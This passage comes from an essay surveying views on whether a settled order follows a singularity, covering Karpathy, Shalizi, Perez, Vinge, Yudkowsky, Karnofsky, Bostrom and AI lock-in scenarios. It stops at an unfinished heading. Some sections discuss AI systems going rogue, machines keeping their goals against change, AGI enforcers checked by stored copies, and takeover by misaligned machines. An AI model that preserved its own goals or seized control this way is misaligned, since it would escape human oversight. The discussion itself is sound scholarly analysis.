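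The thesis is also mainly about speed, and a slow change can still be a large one. The decline of American farming took a century, so families had time to adjust, but by the end almost nobody farmed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who might usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

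### Whether AI would blend into 2 percent growth

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, argued in October 2025 that AI would continue the existing pattern of economic growth. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in figures for gross domestic product and couldn't find them. The iPhone felt like a major change, he said, but the first version lacked most of what made later ones useful, and the improvements spread so slowly that growth stayed on the same curve. He expected the same of AI. When Patel asked whether AGI would set off an intelligence explosion, Karpathy said that it would, but that one had already been going on for decades, since every search engine and programming tool helps engineers build the next.

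Patel replied that the 2 percent was itself the result of a jump, since growth had been about 0.2 percent a year before industrialisation and even lower in the more distant past. Growth had risen tenfold, he said, though a close look at 1770 or 1870 would reveal no single magical invention. He thought AGI could do the same because it would be labour, as if the world had gained ten billion people, while earlier inventions had only helped labour. He compared it to clever, experienced immigrants, who find jobs or start companies on their own without anyone redesigning the economy first.

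Another tenfold rise in the growth rate would bring it to 20 percent a year, and output would double in just under four years. That is much slower than Hanson's forecast of a doubling every few weeks, but it would still make pensions hard to plan.

Karpathy answered that computers had been labour too, and had eliminated plenty of jobs. He was suspicious of the economic records from before the Industrial Revolution. Mostly, he thought Patel was assuming that a complete, flexible mind would arrive all at once. He expected real systems to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. He ended by saying it was really hard to tell.

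The iPhone's lack of a visible effect on growth doesn't settle whether AI is one more invention or the start of an era, because single inventions leave no visible trace in Hanson's theory either, and it still predicts an enormous jump. Patel's strongest modern example, the decades in which Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10 percent a year, is also weaker than it looks. Both were catching up, and an economy already at the frontier has nobody to copy. The comparison with an immigrant is a better argument, because it challenges the idea that AI's effects must come after firms learn how to use it.

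Karpathy's forecast is steady only in its 2 percent growth. He said that a civilisation with superintelligence would look "extremely foreign". He thought the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose both understanding and control, with many autonomous systems competing on behalf of different people and some of them going rogue. Steady growth would therefore be little reassurance to someone who cares mainly about keeping people's role in running society.

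### A singularity that ended in 1918

Another way to defend continuity is to say that people are waiting for something that has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, wrote that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and was over by the close of 1918. (In physics, a past light-cone contains the events that could have affected the observer by now.) He called this a semi-crank notion and defended it by ticking off six things that people expect of a singularity:

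- Technology grew exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far ahead.
- Human life went through a massive and disorienting change, which reached people's surroundings, their ways of thinking and the organisation of society.
- Age-old constraints of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems arose that process information, communicate and control. Shalizi means markets and modern bureaucracies, which treat people as disposable, including the people who make them up.
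- Those systems had an implacable drive to expand and to bring more of the world within their reach.

Henry Adams's straight line to infinity could serve as an example of the first. The fifth is the most interesting because it supplies the superhuman element that a nineteenth-century singularity seems to lack. A market calculates things that no trader could, but Shalizi concedes that these systems are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. His singularity therefore fits Vinge's prediction horizon and Sandberg's shift to new forms of social organisation, but not Good's intelligence explosion, because bureaucracies did not design successively better bureaucracies.

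The economic historian Brad DeLong took up the idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), emphasising work. In the richest cities few people now farm, make cloth, dig or build, and most of those who do control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain and take part in what he calls complicated symbolic interactions, which distribute status and power. Before 1800 the economy changed so slowly that historians could treat it as background, but since about 1750 it has driven events. When DeLong reissued the post, he added that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly.

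DeLong's dates differ from Shalizi's. He describes one stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns the world would grow into. He thought the new world was still only half-made in 2013, when at least a quarter of people lived in ways hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors. He expected their rise from those conditions to take much of the next two centuries. On this account, a settled order does follow a singularity, but it takes several hundred years to form.

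Shalizi's later work places AI in the same history. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article that Shalizi co-wrote, argues that people should stop thinking of large AI models as intelligent agents. The models let people use information that others have accumulated, much as writing and libraries do. In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI resembles markets and bureaucracies because all three rely on "coarse-graining", which means replacing something complicated with a simple summary that people can act on. The price of wheat condenses everything that affects its supply into one number. A census form summarizes a household, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. Each summary leaves things out, which may harm the people it describes badly.

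If Farrell and Shalizi are right, AI raises the kind of problems that societies have faced before and partly solved by political effort. But companies now also sell AI as agents that carry out tasks on their own, which makes the comparison with a library less natural. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that a bureaucracy also acts, though it has no purposes of its own. The dates are a second difficulty. Shalizi's singularity ended in 1918, but the 2026 paper describes one that began two centuries ago and treats AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". If that revolution is still going on, nobody has yet seen the settled order that follows it.

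### How earlier technologies settled

The economist Carlota Perez explains how an upheaval turns into an order in more detail than any of these writers, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the period since 1771 into five surges, each lasting roughly half a century.

| Surge | Opening event | Crisis | Period of wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton and canals | Arkwright's Cromford mill, 1771 | Canal panic, 1793 | Early 1800s |
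| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Railway panic, 1847 | 1850s and 1860s |
| Steel and electricity | Carnegie's Bessemer steelworks, 1875 | Crises of the early 1890s | About 1895 to the First World War |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Crash of 1929 | 1940s to early 1970s |
| Computers and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Dot-com crash, 2000 | Still to come when she wrote |

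A surge begins when a cluster of new technologies becomes cheap and promising. Investors rush to build the new infrastructure, spending far more than the early products can repay. A few people get very rich while old industries and regions decline. Then the bubble bursts. The canals, railways or cables remain, but the laws and institutions still suit the previous technology, and people are angry. Governments and businesses now have to change the rules so that the gains spread. When they manage it, a long period of wide adoption follows, which people later remember as a golden age.

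After 1929, for example, governments created deposit insurance, welfare states and a new international monetary system. Steadier incomes and consumer credit let ordinary families buy the cars and refrigerators that factories could already mass-produce. But a depression and a world war came between the crash and the golden age. Perez does not guarantee that repair will be quick or peaceful, and political choice plays a large part in her theory.

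This is the best account of settlement that the continuity view has, though it interprets only four completed cases, and historians can dispute where each one starts. It also depends on institutions having a couple of decades in which the technology changes slowly enough for new rules to fit it. If AI brought the next surge before society had absorbed the last, institutions might never catch up. In all four cases, the repair worked by drawing people into the new economy, which needed them as workers and customers.

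### Whether people must remain the most capable

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), thinks all such precedents fail for superintelligence. He argues against Altman that people in the past built tools and became more capable by using them, but superintelligence would be more than a tool, and humans would no longer be the smartest minds or the most capable agents. AI would also do any new kinds of jobs the economy produced. He also thinks Altman's picture of the 2030s sets a low standard, since people already loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC.

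Mowshowitz compares the future of work with chess. For a while after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone, but eventually the person added nothing. He thinks medical diagnosis is already following the same pattern, and that a doctor who overrules the machine arguably makes the result worse.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if machines came to have humanlike minds, people would be sharing the Earth with another intelligent form of life for the first time since the Neanderthals died out, and it would be odd to call that normal. This is a large assumption, but anyone who accepts human-level AI and still defends continuity needs some answer to the objection.

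On work, Altman says that people are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. Mowshowitz partly agrees, since he makes an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them. Chess is an example, because people still want to see two humans play. It is unclear how many people could earn a living from such work.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison. They hold that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people think with instruments, institutions and now AI, so AI on its own should be compared with trained people who use it. Chess is unusual, they argue, because computation gives the machine a decisive advantage, and they expect relatively few real tasks to resemble it. In their 2025 essay they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events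 such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. They replied that he had missed the point, since savanna-dwellers had no polls or statistics. But they didn't explain in that reply why the person would still be useful to the team once AI can read the polls too. That has to be tested task by task, and the answer can change within a few years, as it did in chess.

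People have lived for two centuries under systems that can do more than any individual, and have learned to tame them a little, as Farrell and Shalizi could point out. But those systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, run on human minds and bodies. Their operators can strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and a state that needs literate clerks and healthy soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. If the systems ran on machines instead, there would be no human operators to resist in these ways, and the state would lose that reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

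Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that their thesis is a prescription as much as a prediction. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are external to it "and should be". People would then stay in charge because laws and organisations kept them there, whether or not they were the most capable. This is possible, since elected ministers often govern officials who know far more than they do. But firms and governments would have to keep refusing to hand over decisions, even when a machine would decide better and faster and a rival had already let it. Karpathy, who also expects AI to spread slowly and in ordinary ways, thinks they will most likely hand those decisions over gradually.

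## The view that life afterwards will be different in kind

In the forecasts of Hanson and of Narayanan and Kapoor, human minds, or close copies of them, remain at the centre of society. A rival view is that the minds themselves will change. The Industrial Revolution changed people's tools without much changing the people who used them. After a singularity, on this view, the users would be different too, and its supporters expect work and government to change as a result.

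### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The superhuman minds might be computers, computer networks together with their users, people very closely linked to machines, or people whose brains biologists had improved.

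Vinge's argument starts from how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tries out each solution in the world and takes many generations. People can imagine an action and its results before acting, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. It would also use its speed to create still more intelligent machines, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge complained that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

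Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice how hard it was to imagine life after the singularity. They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now, when they extrapolated carefully, they soon reached minds that neither they nor their readers could follow, and felt "an opaque wall across the future". In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he got around the problem in his own novels by having a disaster set technology back, or by inventing a universe in which the limits on progress vary from place to place. The writers' difficulty is only weak evidence about the real future, because a novel, unlike a forecast, needs characters whom readers can care about.

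Vinge often explained the wall with a goldfish. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview for *Wired*, he said that Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would catch up in a day or two, but that nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. Most effects of industrialisation would seem strange to a visitor from the past but could be explained to them.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a 1998 email, he wrote that human minds moved into computers would at first be only weakly superhuman, because the minds themselves would be no greater. Hanson's em society is made up of such minds, so by Vinge's standard it comes before the change in kind.

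### Minds that merge and split

Vinge's most interesting argument assumes a good outcome, in which people become their own successors, treat those who stay unaltered kindly, and can live as long as the universe lasts. Vinge thought that a mind that kept the same capacity would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person after a few thousand years. To live longer it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. People who wanted to live forever might therefore get something closer to a much more capable descendant. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, he compared looking back at this earlier self with looking back at the fertilised egg one grew from. Most adults feel some sympathy with the five-year-old they used to be, but feeling any with the egg takes much more imagination.

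Vinge expected the boundaries between minds to change as well. Speech and writing carry very little of what goes on in a person's head, but he thought strongly superhuman minds would communicate at much higher rates, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies to Hanson's commentators, he compared such minds to bacteria and companies. Bacteria pass genes to other bacteria of very different types, so a strain that loses out can still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its knowledge often survives in other companies. Vinge imagined a worldwide network in which a very large mind might form to work on a hard problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size.

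Vinge thought such a world would not fit the usual ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them. He doesn't spell out why, but the argument would go something like this. Blaming someone for a crime assumes that the person who committed it still exists. Sharing something fairly requires knowing how many people want it, and lying is possible only when one mind cannot look inside another. If a thief and the victim later merged, it would be hard to say who owed what to whom. Vinge expected some other ethics to apply, perhaps with rules for telling self from others by how much information passes between them. He also liked a rule he remembered from Good, to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

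The comparison with companies also gives a reason to doubt him. The law has long had rules for what happens when companies merge or split, including who takes over the debts, and similar rules could presumably cover a being without fixed boundaries. But a company's gains and losses eventually reach human beings, whose boundaries are fixed, and no legal system has yet had to work without such people.

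### Yudkowsky's argument from default assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an even sharper break in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, which he wrote at 18. He thought people went wrong by asking how the singularity would alter their world, because they imagined one change and filled in the rest from everyday life. His reasons for thinking that the rest would go too amount to four steps:

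1. People's default assumptions about society are based on how things have normally gone.
2. Things have gone that way because of evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and the dealings of mortals with limited power.
3. Superintelligence would override or replace all of these causes.
4. The default assumptions would therefore no longer be a guide to anything.

Evolution gave people hunger, jealousy and a strong attachment to their children, and much of law and custom takes these for granted. A superintelligence could redesign minds without them. Yudkowsky's example from physics is a basketball in flight, which uses an astronomical number of particles to do, in effect, one simple calculation. A superintelligence could simulate the ball with a tiny fraction of that matter and use the rest for computing. He wrote that it would not then change the ball back. Trade and politics exist because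 many limited agents with different goals have to share scarce resources. Yudkowsky asked whether conflicting goals, scarcity or even multiple agents would still exist.

He also proposed that anyone making a claim about life after the singularity should be able to program the argument into a machine that begins with no human assumptions. This test is useful even to people who reject his conclusion. For example, the claim that people will always find jobs fails the test until somebody explains why an employer would want them.

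The third step is much weaker than the others. Yudkowsky only asks questions about how agents would deal with one another, and in Hanson's forecast the ems still compete for scarce hardware. The basketball disappears only if something powerful wants computing capacity more than it wants basketball. The argument therefore depends on what a superintelligence would want, and Yudkowsky later rejected that part of his position.

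In 1998 Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding and acting on them. He therefore thought that giving an AI fixed goals was unnecessary and very dangerous. Bostrom disagreed in the same collection. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he couldn't think why anyone would build one. Yudkowsky later agreed that intelligence alone does not make a machine's goals good. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he described his early reasoning as a mistake, and he has asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name.

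He still believed that superintelligence would overturn the human world, and he became far more afraid of it. But his change of mind weakens the 1998 argument. If a superintelligence can have any goal, its goal could be to leave marriage, basketball and parliaments alone. The third step therefore describes what a superintelligence could do, without showing that it would.

### Whether anyone could see past the wall

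Several people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998 thought that life after a singularity might be very different but denied that it would be unknowable. Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison because it puts all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand anything far above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything. Humans have language, which can express a huge range of ideas, and they already have sciences of mind that apply to more than human minds. People had also learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Hanson thought that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

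This is a good answer to the claim that no human could ever understand a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that an unaided human could keep up with one. A programmer can understand any single line of a program, but reading a billion lines at one line a second would take nearly 32 years without sleep, and a superintelligence would presumably have moved on to other things by then.

Bostrom distinguished predicting what posthumans will do from knowing what their experiences will be like, which the goldfish comparison treats as the same. Someone might correctly predict that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, yet have no idea what that pleasure would feel like. Posthumans could be incomprehensible in this sense and still do roughly what people expected. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction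 of the speed of light and that its builders' values would determine much of the rest, so the future would tend towards one of a few end states. He therefore thought that calling the future unpredictable was far too strong.

The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point about insects in an email exchange with colleagues. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it instinctively avoids large animals. Since some people try to catch butterflies, this instinct amounts to a crude but fairly accurate prediction of human behaviour. People might likewise be able to predict a few things about superintelligences that matter to them. Lice and cockroaches have done well living among humans with no better understanding than this. But humans have also wiped out many species whose instincts must have been no worse, so this kind of prediction does not guarantee survival.

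Michael Nielsen looked for limits that would apply to any intelligence. Under relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could be used to send a message into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved this only in 1982, using facts known since the 1920s, so people may still find more limits without any new physics.

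Nielsen's other example comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. In the "succinct circuit value" problem, a short description specifies a logic circuit that can be exponentially larger than the description, and the task is to work out the circuit's output. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen said that the proof also covers quantum computers. It does not, although most experts would expect quantum computers to have the same limit.

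These limits are real, but we can infer little from them about whether a settled order would follow. A society bound by the speed of light could still have any form of government, or none. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and added that people were already bad at forecasting this in their own society.

In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He also found a tamer picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a human being, but it would have extraordinary intuition because of the vast amount of unconscious work supporting it. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. But Vinge seems never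 to have settled the matter. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after a singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

Vinge's best answer is that whether life after the singularity can be understood depends on the observer. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to grow more intelligent along with the machines and expected the change to seem smooth and clear to him. Vinge said that the goldfish problem, that humans could not understand what came afterwards, might then be moot. On this view, the people who joined in could have a settled order that they understood, while those who stayed behind lived in a world that made no sense to them.

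### One skilled mind, copied in an hour

Whether the future will be different in kind is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. The stock market will still be a familiar institution next year, but nobody knows what prices will be. Conversely, economic growth could stay steady while human beings disappeared. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, wrote in the emails of Finney and colleagues that people might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while economists noticed only a modest rise in output.

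The better version of this view therefore takes one new ability and works out which institutions could survive it, without claiming that there is a wall. The writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky does this in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). His digital people are much like Hanson's ems, but he supposes they would have human rights, and his argument doesn't rely on superintelligence. In a companion FAQ, he argues that they would be conscious, because someone whose brain cells were replaced one at a time by digital equivalents would go on behaving, and talking about consciousness, exactly as before. Many philosophers reject this argument, but the effects of copying on work don't depend on it.

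If anyone could copy a skilled mind, such as a surgeon's, in an hour, and each copy could be copied in turn, one surgeon would become 1,024 after ten hours. After twenty hours there would be over a million, about the number of practising doctors in the United States, provided someone had paid for the computers and robotic hands they would need.

A human surgeon needs about thirty years of growing up and training. If people could be copied, society would have to train only one good surgeon and could then make a million copies. Parents might still send children to school to make friends or to understand the world, but few children could expect to earn a living from what they learned there. Every copy would share any mistaken belief the original surgeon held, though copying would also make such mistakes easier to find. Karnofsky points out that researchers could run two copies of the same person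 under different conditions and compare them, which is a far cleaner experiment than social scientists can do now.

One vote per person works because nobody can manufacture voters quickly. A British parliamentary constituency has somewhat over 70,000 voters, and someone whose copies doubled in number every hour could outnumber them all in seventeen hours. Giving one vote to each original and all its copies would prevent this, but a copy who had lived apart for twenty years, with different friends and opinions, would then have to share a vote with thousands of near-strangers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise the same difficulty in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and also apply it to guaranteed incomes, since a payment to every mind would reward whoever made the most minds. A society could keep equal votes by restricting copying, but it would have to control reproduction much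 more strictly than democracies do now.

**Inheritance.** The law is written for people who own things until they die and then leave them to somebody else. A copy of a person remembers earning the original's money and buying the original's house. If the two divide the property equally, the original loses half of what it owns. If the original keeps it all, the copy starts with nothing. They could agree on a division beforehand, as some couples do before marriage, though the copy would be bound by a contract it only remembers signing. When nobody has to die, property might not pass to a younger generation.

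Punishment would be harder to apply to minds that can be copied or sped up. Suppose the surgeon commits fraud on Tuesday. A copy made on Monday is innocent, but ten copies made on Wednesday would all remember doing it, and a court would have to decide whether to punish one of them or all ten. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human could serve a ten-year sentence in under four days. The court could instead replace the offender with Monday's copy, which might count as rehabilitation or as execution. Karnofsky also raises the possibility that whoever runs a virtual world could have complete control over the people inside it.

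If a surgeon backed up their mind last night and an accident destroys the running copy today, they lose one day's memories. This is less serious than death but more serious than ordinary forgetting. Families would need customs for such losses, and the law would need a scale of offences between theft and murder, depending on the age of the backup and whether other copies survived.

The five cases rest on different assumptions. Schooling loses much of its economic purpose even if the copies are software with no feelings or rights. A company that trains an AI system already runs as many copies of it as it has computers for. The problems with voting, inheritance, punishment and death arise only if the copies count as people, or if human beings can copy themselves. A society could deny the copies legal standing and formally keep its institutions, but if the copies were conscious, it would be keeping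 an enormous population of slaves.

A settled order would still be possible. Lawyers could write rules for copies, and after a few generations those rules might feel as natural as the rules about wills. But industrial societies could keep marriage, property and the ballot and extend them to more people, whereas the new order would keep few of the old assumptions. Whether it would be an order for human beings would depend on how many human beings were among the copies.

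### When nothing needs doing

In his 1998 reply to Nielsen, Vinge recalled an earlier suggestion that, after a singularity, people could achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure, along with the question that accompanied it, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Nielsen had shown that the suggestion was too strong, since some clear goals are impossible, but Vinge still expected extreme successes.

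Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about that question. He assumes that superintelligence has arrived safely and that people govern themselves well, and he calls the result a "solved world". People would first lose paid work. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy, because they could fill the time with other things. In deep redundancy, many of those other things would also lose their point. People who exercise to be fit could take a drug instead. A machine that knew somebody's taste well enough could choose better clothes than the person would, which removes one reason to go shopping. Studying would be unnecessary if an engineer could put the knowledge directly into the brain. A very good robot might look after children better than their parents could.

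Deep redundancy has more to do with people's role than with how fast growth is. A solved world could be peaceful and change very little for centuries, even though its inhabitants had nothing they had to do.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that life there would be empty. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and their experiences could have more beauty and understanding in them. They could do things for their own sake, or take on artificial purposes, as players do in a game. They could also find purposes in their relations with others. If a friend wants someone to write a poem without help, no machine can do it for them. Traditions are similar, because a descendant who pays a robot to honour an ancestor has not really honoured the ancestor.

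One reply to worries about redundancy is that people already spend much of their time on activities they value for reasons other than efficiency. They run marathons, for example, even though a car would cover the distance faster. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and argued that life would consist entirely of games in a utopia where everyone already had everything else. Families also give people a sense of purpose that has little to do with efficiency. Status should last too, because even a superintelligence that could give everyone a mansion could not rank everyone first.

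Suits himself had doubts. At the end of the book, his hero imagines people in utopia deciding that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living, and pretending that their work is needed after all. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, offers some evidence for this worry. It describes the unemployed in an Austrian village after its textile factory closed. The men had much more time to read, but loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them. Many lost track of how they spent their days. But they had also lost their wages and their standing in the village, so the study can't show what idleness would do to people who were rich and whose neighbours were all idle too.

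Family is probably the most durable of these sources of purpose, because a child wants a particular parent and not just good care. It is also where being redundant could hurt most. A father who put his daughter to bed himself, knowing a robot would have done it better, would have to hope she preferred him anyway.

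## The view that the next order could be permanent

A fourth view is that the next order might last for millions of years, because the technologies that created it would also remove most of what has brought institutions down in the past. Society would then settle far more firmly after a singularity than it did after industrialisation, whereas the societies in the previous view could keep changing. This outcome is usually called lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and the people living under them can hardly change them. The argument is mainly about who governs and what kind of beings they govern. A permanent government could let growth continue or stop it.

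### Bostrom's tracks and the singleton

Bostrom's 1998 argument that the builders' values would largely determine the future is an early version of this view. The argument depends on the superintelligence keeping those values. Bostrom thought that rebelling to choose a worthier purpose was at most a habit of human minds, not something any sufficiently clever machine would do. In his example, a machine whose only goal was to build park benches would have a reason to keep that goal, because with another goal it would build fewer benches.

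Bostrom argued, in what he called the "track hypothesis", that each set of values influential people might plausibly hold when superintelligence arrives has its own end state, the world that best satisfies those values. Under this hypothesis, once events are on one of these tracks, they continue until they reach its end state.

The next order could be permanent only if nobody could overturn it. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom described a world order that could meet this condition. A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. This could be a dictator or a machine. It could also be a democratic world government, or even a moral code that everyone followed, provided the code included effective means of enforcement, so permanent rule by a singleton would not have to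 be tyranny.

### Storing instructions without losing any

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, divided the case for permanence into three claims, each of which assumes that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed instructions about values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that faithfully followed those instructions until something outside stopped them.
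3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what people could do, and the paper says much less about whether they would. It also defines lock-in more loosely, counting a feature of the future as locked in once most of the uncertainty about it has gone. By this definition, a society could be locked into a cycle of booms and busts.

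The first claim is that AGI could keep institutions from forgetting what their founders thought. Industrial societies wrote their rules down, but a constitution preserves only a few thousand words of its drafters' thinking, and nobody can ask them about the rest. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, such as emulations of the founders or AI systems that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. Later officials could consult these minds on anything.

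A stored mind would be a computer file, and files decay as stray radiation or worn parts turn a 0 into a 1. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping on any given day, and every night a computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two flip on the same day. If $p$ is the chance that one copy flips, and the copies fail independently, the chance of this is

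$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is about three in a million. Each further pair of copies makes an error several hundred times less likely.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority per day | Average time until one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 900 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 270,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 78 million years |

The table describes a single bit, and a mind would contain a great many. But even at the assumed error rate, which is far worse than that of ordinary computer memory, 17 copies of each bit would keep a trillion bits intact for over 100 million years on average. Error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

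A majority vote does not help if one event ruins every copy, so the copies would have to be in different parts of the world, and people or machines would have to keep replacing the hardware. These are ordinary engineering problems. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case solid, which seems right.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how the second claim might come true in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his scenario, one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, and designs its robot soldiers and police to obey that AGI in any dispute. It also stores copies of the original AGI. As the working systems learn and change, officials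 reload an original to check that the systems still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Such a regime would have no succession crises. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy two years after Mao's. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. It also cites an analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power before they get old, so longer lives would do little to preserve a regime that remained vulnerable to coups and revolts.

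*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters, who can desert. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. On this view, a loyal machine army would remove that risk, because robots built to obey their commander would have stormed the building.

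MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind to fill every post in the Politburo, the army and the police. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a person can conflict, because each wants its own happiness, and that two Stalins might both expect to be in charge. They prefer AI systems designed from the start to care about the institution.

The regime might not need to suppress its citizens. If most new beings are AI systems, somebody will choose what they want, and biotechnology might eventually let parents choose what their children want. MacAskill therefore expects the subjects of a future dictatorship to approve of it sincerely. The same technologies could also fix the moral views of a free society. He recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, a generation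 that gave its successors its own moral views would end that progress, even without a dictator.

All this requires a solution to the alignment problem, which nobody has yet found. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime would need to solve only an easy version of the problem, because machines of about human ability would be enough and a regime without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them. If alignment fails altogether, the paper adds, the likely result is rule by machines with goals nobody chose, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

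A more serious difficulty is that someone must interpret stored instructions in cases the founders never imagined. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote to every person, and a citizen then makes a million copies of herself. Officials could wake a founder's stored mind and ask for a ruling, but they would first have to explain what copying is, and their explanation might influence the answer. If the world had changed so much that the founder needed years of briefing, the founder might no longer think as the original did by the end of it. It is hard to say when such a change would be corruption and when it would be a sensible response to new facts.

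Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies of the founder, telling each one the facts in a different order, and seeing whether they agree. Less-informed copies could also review the reasoning of better-informed ones and object if it broke a rule they had never wanted broken. These checks would catch errors caused by how the facts were presented, but would be much worse at catching a mistake that every copy was prone to make. Majority voting protects a file because its copies fail independently. Copies of one mind share its blind spots, so a bad argument that persuades one of them may persuade them all.

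A regime that feared this could avoid the dangerous questions by forbidding philosophy, or by halting technological progress so that no new cases arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without developing at all. The case for permanence is therefore strongest for a society willing to give up discovery and growth, which many founders would consider too great a sacrifice.

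### Keeping rivals out

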